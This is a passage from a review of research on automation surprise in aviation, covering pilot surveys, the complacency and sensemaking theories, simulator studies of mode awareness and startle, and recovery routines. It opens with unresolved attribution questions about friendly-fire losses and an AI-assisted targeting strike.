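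A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer thought a missile from the ground was the most likely explanation. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported a Congressional Research Service tally that lists the three losses as friendly fire, which could mean fire from a fighter or a missile battery. If a pilot did fire, the incident may have had little to do with automated air defence, so it would be premature to count it alongside the Patriot cases before investigators establish what happened.

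The same caution applies to an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blames "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected.

Attribution is harder still when software helps choose targets on the ground. Early in the same war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says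 there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts may be compatible. Software can process an outdated record as designed and still present a school as a military target. People can also rely too heavily on a system that is working correctly. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need to know how the records described the building, what the software did with them, and what the people who approved the strike saw and checked. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

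## What pilots report about automation surprise in routine flying

Accident investigators study surprises that ended badly. To learn about the others, researchers have to ask pilots or read the reports pilots choose to file. By the late 1980s, Wiener's questionnaires had shown that surprise was common, but not how often each pilot experienced it or what the consequences were. A survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots gives estimates of both. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, used it to estimate how common surprises are. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used part of the same data to test two theories of why they happen.

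### Three surprises a year

The researchers recruited pilots through a mailing from the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, through pilots' websites and in person at briefings before flights. *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, a notice on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, appears to be one of the invitations. It was addressed to commercial pilots and described a questionnaire of 20 questions about automation surprise that would take about ten minutes. The median respondent was 38 years old, had 7,500 flying hours and flew 28 flights a month.

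The questionnaire asked pilots to describe their most recent surprise, and gave "What is it doing now?" as an example of what they might have said at the time. Of the 200 pilots, 180 reported an event. One said that programming a new approach while already flying one in LNAV may cause the aircraft to turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

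De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. About one in ten led to an undesired aircraft state, the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per pilot per year | 28 × 12 | 336 |
| Flights per surprise | 336 ÷ 3 | 112 |
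| Undesired aircraft states per pilot per year | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3, or one every 3.3 years |
| Flights per undesired aircraft state | 336 ÷ 0.3 | 1,120 |

If every undesired aircraft state is serious enough to report, each pilot has a reportable event about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts give a range of one to three years. The single case of damage is not enough to estimate a rate.

These estimates come from volunteers. Pilots with a good story may have been more willing to take part, which would raise the figure, while any forgotten surprises would lower it. Someone who replied to the forum notice asked whether hindsight would bias pilots' recollections. The same person thought pilots should ask what they had told the automation to do, instead of "What is it doing now?"

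*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) used a questionnaire modelled on the Dutch one and found a similar figure. The 145 pilots who responded in June 2021 reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in their last year of operations, with a margin of error of 0.40. A third reported none. Mode confusion is only one kind of automation surprise, so a lower figure is to be expected, and the pandemic may also have reduced how much these pilots flew. About 81 per cent of them flew the Boeing 737, and the modes they most often named as confusing were all VNAV modes.

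Both surveys found that a typical pilot notices a few automation surprises a year, but both relied on volunteers, which is a weakness. The Brazilian researchers recruited theirs through a pilots' association and message groups.

Less experienced pilots reported more surprises in both countries. In Brazil, 12 per cent of pilots with up to 4,000 flying hours had gone a year without mode confusion, compared with 53 per cent of those with more than 12,000. This is hard to reconcile with Mauro and colleagues' finding that experience did not help pilots to explain surprises. Perhaps pilots learn when the automation will do something odd without learning why. Or they may stop thinking of familiar oddities as surprises, in which case their reporting fewer surprises is little evidence of how well they understand the automation. De Boer and Hurts also found more surprises with complex modes and during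 duty periods longer than eight hours.

### Complacency or a failing frame

The first theory that De Boer and Dekker tested comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). They proposed that complacency and automation bias are both problems of attention. When a system works well for months, nothing contradicts the operator's trust in it, so the operator checks it less and gives more attention to other tasks. This habit, which they call learned carelessness, grows as long as nothing goes wrong. The operator may even look at a display without taking in what it shows. By the time the system does something unexpected, the operator has lost track of it.

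In laboratory experiments, complacency appears mainly when the operator also has other work to do by hand. De Boer and Dekker call the complacency model normative because its standard for the operator is some ideal division of attention.

The rival theory is about how pilots interpret events. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) start from the idea of a frame, a person's current explanation of what is going on. Pilots build a frame from their knowledge and a few cues. The frame shapes what they expect, and therefore where they look next. They are surprised when they notice something that does not fit it.

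The pilots can then explain away the odd observation and keep the frame, extend the frame to cover it, compare several explanations, or switch to a new one. If no explanation works in time, they may stop looking and take control. The model links two such cycles, one for each pilot, through what the pilots tell each other and what the aircraft does.

Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots from western European airlines for 50 to 90 minutes each. The pilots described 48 surprises, some of which had more to do with weather or air traffic control than with automation. In one case, a first officer was alone in the cockpit when a warning showed a fuel imbalance. The first officer found 600 kilograms less in one wing tank than in the other, decided there was a leak and took out the leak checklist. The captain returned and accepted the diagnosis, and they followed the checklist and shut down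 a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged fuel cross-feed valve. Neither pilot had noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as it had before take-off.

Those pilots were working through a problem, so they were not complacent in any ordinary sense. But they looked for evidence that supported their first idea, even though the checklist contained steps for ruling out other causes.

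Another crew, descending after a long night flight, received a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, although every airspeed indicator showed the same speed. They first assumed the warning was false. Then the wind-shear warning system reported a failure, the autothrottle added power and the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and flew by hand, which he could do without knowing the cause. The crew never found an explanation that fitted everything.

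Some interviewees thought a confused pilot should take manual control. Others preferred to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation first, because the automation may be controlling the aircraft adequately and flying by hand adds work.

Interviews like these work well for showing how a surprise feels to the pilot and how one wrong idea leads to the next. They can't show how common each pattern is, and Rankin and colleagues did not try to count. Fourteen of the 20 pilots were instructors or examiners, who may reflect on their mistakes more than most pilots do. Rankin and colleagues also developed their model from these cases, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it.

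### What the Dutch answers can decide

De Boer and Dekker drew three pairs of predictions from the two theories and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Dutch pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust in the automation fall after a surprise? | It may fall considerably after a single event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% chose the upper half of the scale of lost trust |
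| How does the surprise come to light? | Through an alert or the other pilot | The pilot notices once the mismatch is large enough | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had an alert, 5% heard from the other pilot |
| What is the main cause? | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Not knowing how the automation behaves in the situation | Mixed, with "system malfunction" the most common answer |

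They concluded that the sensemaking model fitted on all three points, and that airlines and manufacturers would gain more from tackling the system's complexity than from trying to correct pilots' performance. Dekker had long argued that terms such as "complacency" blame the operator and explain nothing, and his study of the Amsterdam crash had also warned against judging crews in hindsight. His earlier views do not make the conclusion wrong, but each of the three comparisons is weaker than it looks.

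The answers about trust are weak evidence against the complacency model, under which trust may fall after one failure but need not. Although 59 per cent of pilots reported no change, the other 41 per cent lost at least a little trust. A pilot who finds he typed in the wrong altitude has no reason to trust the computer less, and a pilot with thousands of hours has been surprised before. De Boer and Dekker themselves note that researchers have found no strong link between poor monitoring and high self-reported trust. If so, asking pilots about their trust cannot show whether they were checking the automation too little.

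The figure of 89 per cent partly reflects the question. Pilots who recall exclaiming "What is it doing now?" are usually recalling something they noticed, so the figure excludes surprises that nobody noticed, which are the ones that complacency would best explain.

Pilots said they had noticed the surprise themselves about 18 times as often as they said a colleague had pointed it out. An airliner has two pilots, so when one spots a problem first, the other could report that a colleague pointed it out. If pilots remembered and reported both experiences equally, the two answers would be about equally common. Both pilots notice some surprises at the same time, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap. In Brazil the gap was smaller but still large, at 81 per cent to 17 per cent. De Boer and Dekker considered the explanation that pilots might remember their own successes better, or prefer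 to think they had resolved the problem themselves, and called it "slightly far-fetched", but the imbalance makes it look quite likely.

The statistical tests rule out the possibility that pilots spread their answers across the options by chance, but do not compare one theory with the other.

### Counting the causes

Pilots could choose several reasons for the same surprise, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. De Boer and Dekker report some results as percentages of the surprises and others as percentages of the reasons, which makes overtrust look rarer than it was. Thirty-eight pilots blamed too much trust or complacency. The paper reports this as 12 per cent of the reasons, but it is 21 per cent of the surprises.

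| Cause | Percentage in the paper | If a share of 180 events | If a share of 315 reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | About 113 | 198, which is impossible |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | About 43 | About 76 |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | About 34 | About 60 |
| Too much trust or complacency | 12% | Not applicable, since the paper gives the count | 38 |
| Lack of situation awareness | 8% | Not applicable, since the paper gives the count | 25 |

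The 63 per cent for malfunction must be a share of events, because as a share of reasons it would mean that malfunction applied to more events than there were. The percentages for wrong input and lack of knowledge are probably shares of events too, although the paper does not give counts for them. If they were shares of reasons, the five causes in the table would account for 312 of the 315 reasons, leaving only three for the four other causes on the printed list and the box marked "other".

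In that case, pilots blamed overtrust about as often as lack of knowledge (38 times against roughly 34), and the comparison would no longer favour the sensemaking model. Answers to a separate question, about how often each cause contributes to surprises generally, give that model slightly more support, with lack of knowledge averaging 3.1 and overtrust 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The case for the sensemaking model therefore depends on the 63 per cent of events in which pilots blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these as misunderstandings. They point out that a "malfunction" could be a broken system, a system that works as built but not as its designer intended, or a system that works properly but not as the pilot expects. They argue that the last should be the most common because regulators demand very high reliability.

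Results from Mauro and colleagues make this plausible. They asked pilots to explain events in which the automation had worked correctly. In one, the aircraft approached the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline at too sharp an angle and flew through it. A pilot flying by hand could make the same mistake, and 83 per cent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In another, the aircraft missed an altitude limit during a VNAV descent that the crew had programmed properly. Just 21 per cent gave only acceptable explanations, and 61 per cent gave none. Many pilots evidently cannot explain some things that working automation does, and might well call them malfunctions.

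But this does not establish how many of the Dutch pilots were mistaken. The questionnaire offered lack of knowledge as a separate answer, and most pilots did not choose it. Equipment also does sometimes fail. Trippe and Mauro examined reports that American airline crews filed about surprises in 2012. In the 213 cases where they could identify the source, they attributed 66 per cent to pilots' actions and 24 per cent to the automation or another aircraft system. They could rarely confirm a malfunction, because pilots who called in maintenance engineers seldom reported what the engineers found. Matching pilots' accounts with maintenance records would settle the question, but this is difficult with an anonymous survey.

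The Brazilian answers differ again, with pilots most often blaming high workload and lack of situation or mode awareness (41 mentions each). Fatigue received 31 mentions, lack of knowledge about modes 30, malfunction 27 and confidence in the automation 15. Workload and lost awareness fit the complacency model, in which competing tasks draw attention away, although few pilots blamed overconfidence. Part of the difference comes from the question, since pilots asked about mode confusion have less reason to think of broken equipment.

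The Dutch survey is good evidence that routine surprises seldom destroy pilots' trust, but it does little to help researchers choose between the theories, which may be compatible in some cases. Complacency can explain why a pilot does not look at a display, and a mistaken frame can explain why looking does not help. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to record what pilots checked before the surprise rather than rely on their memories.

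### What pilots say about their own checking

One airline survey asked pilots directly about checking. Hemant Bhana, writing in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine AeroSafety World (2010), searched more than 560 incident reports from American airline flights for behaviour that suggested complacency. Bhana then asked pilots at one US airline questions based on that behaviour. About 273 of roughly 6,000 pilots responded.

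About 89 per cent of the pilots said they checked the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance on at least 86 per cent of flights. After a runway change or similar event that required new FMS entries, 54 per cent said they checked the automation's mode that consistently. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20 per cent did, and 13 per cent hardly ever checked.

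Bhana compared these answers with the airline's manual, which had emphatic instructions for both pilots to verify the route but very little guidance about checking the mode after an interruption. Bhana concluded that clear written procedures reduce complacency. This inference is reasonable, but pilots may check the route more for other reasons. People also tend to overstate their diligence, and no one compared the answers with what these pilots did in flight. If Bhana is right, complacency depends partly on how an airline writes its procedures, which makes De Boer and Dekker's contrast between faults in the person and faults in the system less sharp.

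Pilots also seem to rate their own abilities more highly than those of pilots in general. In Bhana's survey, 93 per cent were confident or very confident that they could switch off all the automation and fly by hand in any weather if it misbehaved. Yet AINonline's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 72 per cent of 151 respondents to a European regulator's survey thought it difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, and 68 per cent thought the tasks involved could be beyond pilots' capabilities. The surveys asked different questions, since pilots cannot choose when to take over after a sudden disconnection, but pilots' confidence in their own skill is weak evidence that they have it.

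Sarter and Woods used a different method to study pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority than that of the aircraft they had studied earlier. They collected examples of surprises and asked pilots how they monitored the aircraft. They regarded surprises as symptoms of a mismatch between people's abilities and the machine's. De Boer and Hurts took much the same view, attributing surprises to the complexity of systems and interfaces rather than to errors of thinking. A collection of examples can show what kinds of surprise occur on a new aircraft, but not how often they occur.

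More recently, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed airline pilots about their experience using a method for managing both reactions in flight. Landman (2017) distinguishes startle, a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. An event that develops slowly can therefore surprise pilots without startling them. The gradual loss of airspeed on the approach to Amsterdam was such an event until the control column began to shake.

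### Frequent and harmless, rare and lethal

Trippe and Mauro searched the American database of voluntary incident reports for 2012 and found 558 airline reports that mentioned automation, 234 of which described a surprise. In 64 per cent of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. About one in ten of the surprises in the Dutch survey had led to an undesired aircraft state. The two measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that pilots mostly file reports about the more serious events.

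The sources also differ on who notices the surprise. None of the Dutch pilots said that air traffic control had noticed it. In the American reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20 per cent of all cases, and in 69 per cent of cases where the aircraft had left its course. Pilots have more reason to file a report once a controller has seen the deviation, so the database probably overstates how often controllers notice. The Dutch survey probably understates it, because its question led pilots to recall moments when they caught the automation doing something odd.

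Much of the contrast between surveys and accident reports comes from the cases each one includes. Surveys cover pilots who survived and noticed that something had happened, while investigators examine the few cases in which the crew noticed too late or could not recover. Both can be accurate about their own cases and still give opposite impressions of the danger.

Automation surprises are far more common than accidents. *Solving the Brittleness Problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) cites an industry figure of 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2019. At the Dutch rate of one surprise per 112 flights, a million flights would produce about 8,900 surprises, counting only one pilot on each flight. That is about 8,000 surprises for every accident, whether or not the accident involved automation. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction between the crew and the automatic flight systems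 was a causal factor in 20 per cent of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. If the same share applied to all accidents, there would be about 40,000 surprises for each accident involving such a problem. These figures come from different periods and places, so they give only a rough idea of scale, but they show why a sample of 180 remembered surprises would be unlikely to include a disaster, even if pilots who died could be surveyed.

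Most surprises are harmless because the crew has time to correct them, and how much time they have depends on the phase of flight. In the American reports, 55 per cent of surprises occurred during arrival and approach, and 13 per cent in cruise. Brazilian pilots also named approach, go-around and descent as the phases most prone to mode confusion. In these phases, pilots change modes and enter new instructions most often and have less height to recover from a mistake.

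When crews do notice the problem, they can often recover without taking over completely. In the 200 American cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the automation in use before and after the surprise, 55 per cent of crews used some automation to recover and 45 per cent switched to flying by hand. This partly supports the interviewees who preferred to assess the situation before disconnecting everything, although the reports do not show which choice worked better.

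The same event can lead to a harmless surprise or a fatal one. Pilots who landed the Amsterdam aircraft safely on earlier flights with the same autothrottle fault could have reported in a survey a surprise with no serious consequence. The crew that crashed would have had nothing to report until the last few seconds. A fall in reported surprises therefore does not prove that an airline's flights have become safer, because reports would also fall if pilots were noticing less.

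## Simulator experiments on mode awareness and surprise

Surveys miss any surprise that the pilot never noticed. In a simulator, researchers can introduce a mode change, so they know exactly when it happened and can observe whether the pilot notices it. An hour-long session can also include several situations that an airline pilot might not meet for years.

### Testing what pilots know

Sarter and Woods based a test on incidents they had collected from Boeing 737-300 pilots. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator used to teach the flight management system. Fourteen already flew the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer triggered failures and, in quiet moments, asked questions such as which mode labels the pilot expected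 to see next.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering an altitude limit, but unusual situations caused far more trouble. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, sixteen of the twenty pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the thrust levers forward again. Seven did not know how to leave approach mode on the final descent, which they might have to do if a controller turned them away from other traffic. Another seven suggested at least one method that does not work. When the observer cut off the glideslope signal, its pointer and the steering bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

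Pilots also had trouble with familiar events. Only five could name both mode labels that appear during a take-off with the autothrottle on. Some pilots had the right knowledge but did not use it. Three remembered the autothrottle only when the observer asked whether they would disconnect it.

The experienced pilots did better than the trainees on some tasks. None of the six trainees could say what the autopilot does if a pilot selects too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode, while nine of the fourteen experienced pilots could. Five trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to engage the mode that would use it; only two experienced pilots did this. But the experienced pilots still had more trouble than Sarter and Woods had expected from earlier survey answers. One participant commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods argued that pilots can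 go a long time without discovering such a gap because they stick to a few methods they know well. This fits Javaux's theory that pilots forget conditions they rarely meet, but Javaux developed the theory to explain these results, so they cannot also confirm it.

Some of the answers may understate how well pilots would perform in flight. The pilots answered a question about abandoning a take-off but did not have to carry one out. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case", which would have worked.

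### A more independent aircraft

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) moved on to the Airbus A320 and to a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a whole flight with its normal duties. Mode errors and automation surprises still happened, but pilots had more opportunities to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want. Sarter and Woods thought the A320's greater autonomy and more closely connected functions might explain this.

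So the newer design did not eliminate mode errors, and it created more opportunity for errors of omission. These are harder to guard against because the pilot has not taken an action that would prompt a check of the result. The comparison with the 737 is loose, however, because the aircraft, simulators and scenarios all differed.

One trap in the A320 was a window that showed both descent angle and vertical speed as two digits, so the two looked alike. The display came under suspicion after an A320 crashed in January 1992 while descending towards Strasbourg at about 3,300 feet a minute. The trap was simple enough to remove by changing the display, and a later modification showed vertical speed in four digits.

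### A wrong descent mode

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the suspected error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in cloud using a head-up display, a sheet of glass that shows flight information over the view ahead. The researchers told them the study was about when pilots could see the runway and take over by hand. On each approach, the pilot asked an experimenter acting as copilot to set a descent angle of about three degrees. On the fourth approach, the experimenter instead set a descent rate of 3,200 feet a minute.

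| When the pilot acted | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| At once, on seeing the nose drop | 1 |
| After losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| After losing about 2,800 feet, some 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Not before the aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

Ten of the twelve pilots (83 per cent) let the aircraft get dangerously low. With so few pilots, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval).

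All of these pilots remarked on the high rate of descent and were worried by it. Some asked for the speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, without realising that the autopilot was not following an angle. Many hesitated because they were confused or thought that the angle they had asked for required such a steep descent. Only one pilot recognised that the autopilot was in the wrong mode, and two others noticed the mode labels only after they had taken control. This behaviour seems closer to the sensemaking theory, in which people explain away what does not fit, than to complacency.

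The set-up made the error hard to catch. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the one in the simulator did not show the autopilot mode. The simulator had no ground-proximity warning, because the Strasbourg aircraft had none. The copilot, who would normally be a second check, had introduced the error deliberately. But the mode was displayed elsewhere in the cockpit, and no pilot checked what the copilot had selected. Johnson and Pritchett tested only one arrangement of displays, so their results cannot show how much a better one would help.

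### Looking at the mode and missing it

Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois used an eye tracker to record what pilots looked at, which Johnson and Pritchett had to infer from comments. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the method. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two American airlines flew a simulator of it from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Controllers changed the pilots' runway and took them off their planned path, and at three points the researchers displayed a false mode on the annunciator. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the modes work.

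The results, published in 2007, showed that pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes one event in detail. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, a version of VNAV that holds the current altitude and will not start the planned descent. Four of the twenty pilots corrected this in time. Of the other sixteen, nine looked at the label and did nothing, and seven apparently never looked. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level, as was the 737 crew whose computer held the old cruising altitude.

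The Dutch survey could not separate complacency from misunderstanding because it did not record what pilots checked beforehand. This experiment did, and its results suggest that both matter. A reminder to check the annunciator might have helped the seven pilots who had not looked at it, but probably not the nine who had.

The reason those nine did nothing is less certain. They may not have known what VNAV ALT would do. They may also have looked at the label without taking it in, which the complacency theory predicts as well. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds wander while their eyes stay on a display, and that people overlook things they do not expect. In one experiment, almost half of the people following one part of the action in a video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Eye tracking can also miss things that pilots do notice, since they pick up some movement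 from the corner of the eye. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots do, what they say and what they know about the modes.

If the nine lacked knowledge, training is part of the remedy, but training time has been short. Mumaw wrote in 2000 that conversion courses concentrated on how to operate the automation and taught too little about why and when to use each mode. Training managers similarly told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. The 737 study showed that some gaps in knowledge can go unnoticed there.

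In an airliner, a second pilot may catch what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 complete Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator, with the pilots swapping roles between flights. Jarvis suggested that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may be parallel monitoring, in which both pilots watch the same things at the same time, and this would weaken the second check. Suppose each pilot has an 80 per cent chance of missing a wrong mode, as in the VNAV ALT event. Two pilots who check independently would both miss it 64 per cent of the time, but two who always look at the same things and miss the same things would both miss it 80 per cent of the time.

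### Startle and surprise

The surprises in these experiments came without the startle that a lightning strike or a loud bang produces. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the startle reflex unfolds. Facial muscles react within about 14 milliseconds. Simple movements are impaired for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and a person may process information poorly for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person finds a new explanation. Startle can occur without surprise, because people flinch at a loud noise even when they expect it.

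To measure the effect of surprise, researchers need to give pilots the same emergency with and without it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) compared airline pilots' responses to familiar versions of emergencies they practise and to unexpected versions. Pilots took longer to respond when the event was unexpected. In *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, Landman (2019) notes that Casner, Geven and Williams did not report checking whether the pilots were actually surprised.

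Landman's own experiment compared how pilots handled the same stall when they expected it and when they did not. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls, in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. Each then met the test stall twice. In one version, the pilots knew it would happen as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement. The researchers asked them to look down and rate how sick they felt, and at that moment a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Some pilots met the surprise version first and others the expected one, so practice could not explain the difference between the two.

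| Recovery step | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle promptly | 55% | 30% |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 80% | 30% |
| Respond to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 50% | 25% |
| Trim the nose down | 45% | 15% |

On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four steps when warned and only one when surprised. Sixteen of the twenty did worse in the surprise version, three did the same and one did better. Their ratings and physical reactions confirmed that they were more surprised and startled in that version. However, no one came near the aircraft's safety limits.

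This is the clearest evidence that an unexpected event can disrupt a procedure that pilots have only just practised. Only the surprised pilots were looking away when the stall began, however, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of surprise. It also concerns a stall, for which pilots have a standard recovery procedure. A crew whose autopilot has not started the descent as expected often has no such procedure and must first work out why.

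In two further experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, Landman misled participants about which way the aircraft was banking and then asked them to level it. Some misread the artificial horizon and rolled the wrong way. Landman thought they reacted too quickly for stress to be the cause, which suggests that the false expectation led to the error.

### Practising for surprise

Predictable training prepares pilots poorly for surprise. Landman taught two groups of ten pilots the same skills. One group practised them in varied circumstances, in mixed order and with little warning. The other practised one type at a time in fixed circumstances and always knew what was coming. When both groups later met a new situation, the pilots with varied training were more likely to use what they had practised, and more of them landed successfully.

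Varied practice prepares pilots for problems related to the ones they have practised. Landman also tested a checklist, known as COOL, that pilots could use in any surprise: calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead. Twelve pilots trained with it and twelve without, and all then flew four surprising scenarios. The checklist group planned ahead better, but their immediate responses were worse, because they tended to start the checklist too soon.

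A third method, from the aviation industry, was a slow turn of the head from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot. An airline taught it in a regular training session, but very few pilots used it in the scenario that followed, and they had a low opinion of it. Pilots in the two studies had received different amounts of explanation and practice, so the results do not prove that the head turn works less well than COOL.

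Other trials point towards short routines. Vlaskamp and colleagues report that, in a test funded by Europe's aviation regulator, pilots who had learned a similar routine were better at gathering facts before drawing conclusions. In a 2023 study, pilots preferred a three-step routine (aviate, breathe, check) to the four steps of COOL, though their preference isn't evidence that they flew better.

### What a simulator can establish

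Simulators are best suited to controlled comparisons. Landman's stall experiment compared the same pilots in the same emergency with and without surprise, so something about the surprise version must have caused the worse recoveries. The studies of the 737, the 747 and the descent mode made no such comparison. They show that experienced pilots can miss or misunderstand a mode, and roughly where the difficulty lies, but not how much a different display or training course would help.

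Small samples also limit the comparisons. With ten pilots in each group, even success rates of 80 and 40 per cent would not differ significantly by the usual standard. Such an experiment could therefore fail to detect a worthwhile effect of a training method.

These experiments also do not show how often pilots make the same errors in service, because the researchers deliberately introduced difficult events. Woods and Sarter saw such breakdowns directly in simulator studies but found them only occasionally in airline flights.

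Using a simulator can distort results in either direction. Pilots expect something to go wrong, which should make them quicker to notice it, and they know that nobody will die. Vlaskamp and colleagues add that startle can be much stronger in real flight, and that pilots may use a routine in the simulator simply because an instructor expects it. Unfamiliar displays and an uncooperative copilot make a task harder than in service. The percentages therefore do not apply to airline flying, though the kinds of error apply better, because crews have reported the same ones from ordinary flights.

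### The Reset Method in airline service

One large European airline has used a recovery routine called the Reset Method in service since 2017. Pilots can choose from five steps: announce a reset, press back into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax the shoulders and arms, and check how the other pilot is doing. They are meant to use it after they have the flight path under control and before they start to diagnose the problem. This order should keep them from starting the routine too early, which caused trouble with COOL.

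Vlaskamp and colleagues surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of these, 217 had experienced startle or surprise in flight, and 85 of them (39 per cent) had used the method. The other 132 could give more than one reason for not using it:

- 56 were unfamiliar with it;
- 22 had to act urgently;
- 16 had not been very startled;
- 13 had not recognised the reaction;
- 9 forgot;
- 7 did not expect it to help.

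Some of the 56 were remembering events from before the airline introduced the method, so 39 per cent understates its use among pilots who knew it. Excluding all 56 would raise the figure to 53 per cent.

Most users checked on their colleague (71 per cent) and most took deep breaths (68 per cent), but only 22 per cent announced a reset. Of the 85 users, 71 found the method moderately or very useful, and the greatest benefit they reported was lower stress. At most 14 per cent reported a harmful effect on any one point, such as their decisions or their awareness of the situation.

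The survey recorded pilots' opinions, which may be too favourable. Only about 7 per cent of the airline's pilots replied. Instructors made up 35 per cent of respondents, compared with about 20 per cent of the airline's pilots, and two of the researchers work for the airline. The survey cannot show whether pilots who used the method handled their emergencies better than those who did not.

Pilots may not use a routine they like in training, partly because it is hardest to use in the situations where it would help most. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox". Pilots thought the routine would be hardest to apply when the aircraft was out of its normal attitude, and 10 per cent thought it would then be impossible. Vlaskamp and colleagues suggest cutting the routine to three steps and teaching pilots to carry out the immediate actions first.

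The survey also asked pilots to rate the method for eight imagined situations. They rated it most suitable for lightning strikes and failures without a clear cause. Automation surprise was among the situations for which they rated it least suitable, even though they thought it would be fairly easy to apply there. A reset may give a pilot the time and calm to look at the mode label again, but the pilot still has to know what the label means.

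## Experiments on how much to automate and how much to show

The simulator studies of airline pilots used cockpits as their manufacturers had built them. Other researchers vary how much of the work the automation does and observe how people cope, both while it is working and after it fails. Still others keep the automation the same and vary how much its display shows about what it is doing and why.

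### Four stages of work

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Patriot missile system can do all four. Its radar finds an object, its software classifies the object and selects it for engagement, and a launcher fires.

A designer can also automate each stage to a different level. Sheridan's ten-level scale describes these levels for the choosing stage. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. Researchers can use this rule to rank some designs, but not to measure how automated each one is. For example, they cannot say whether a machine that does all of the analysis and none of the choosing is more automated than one that does a little of both.

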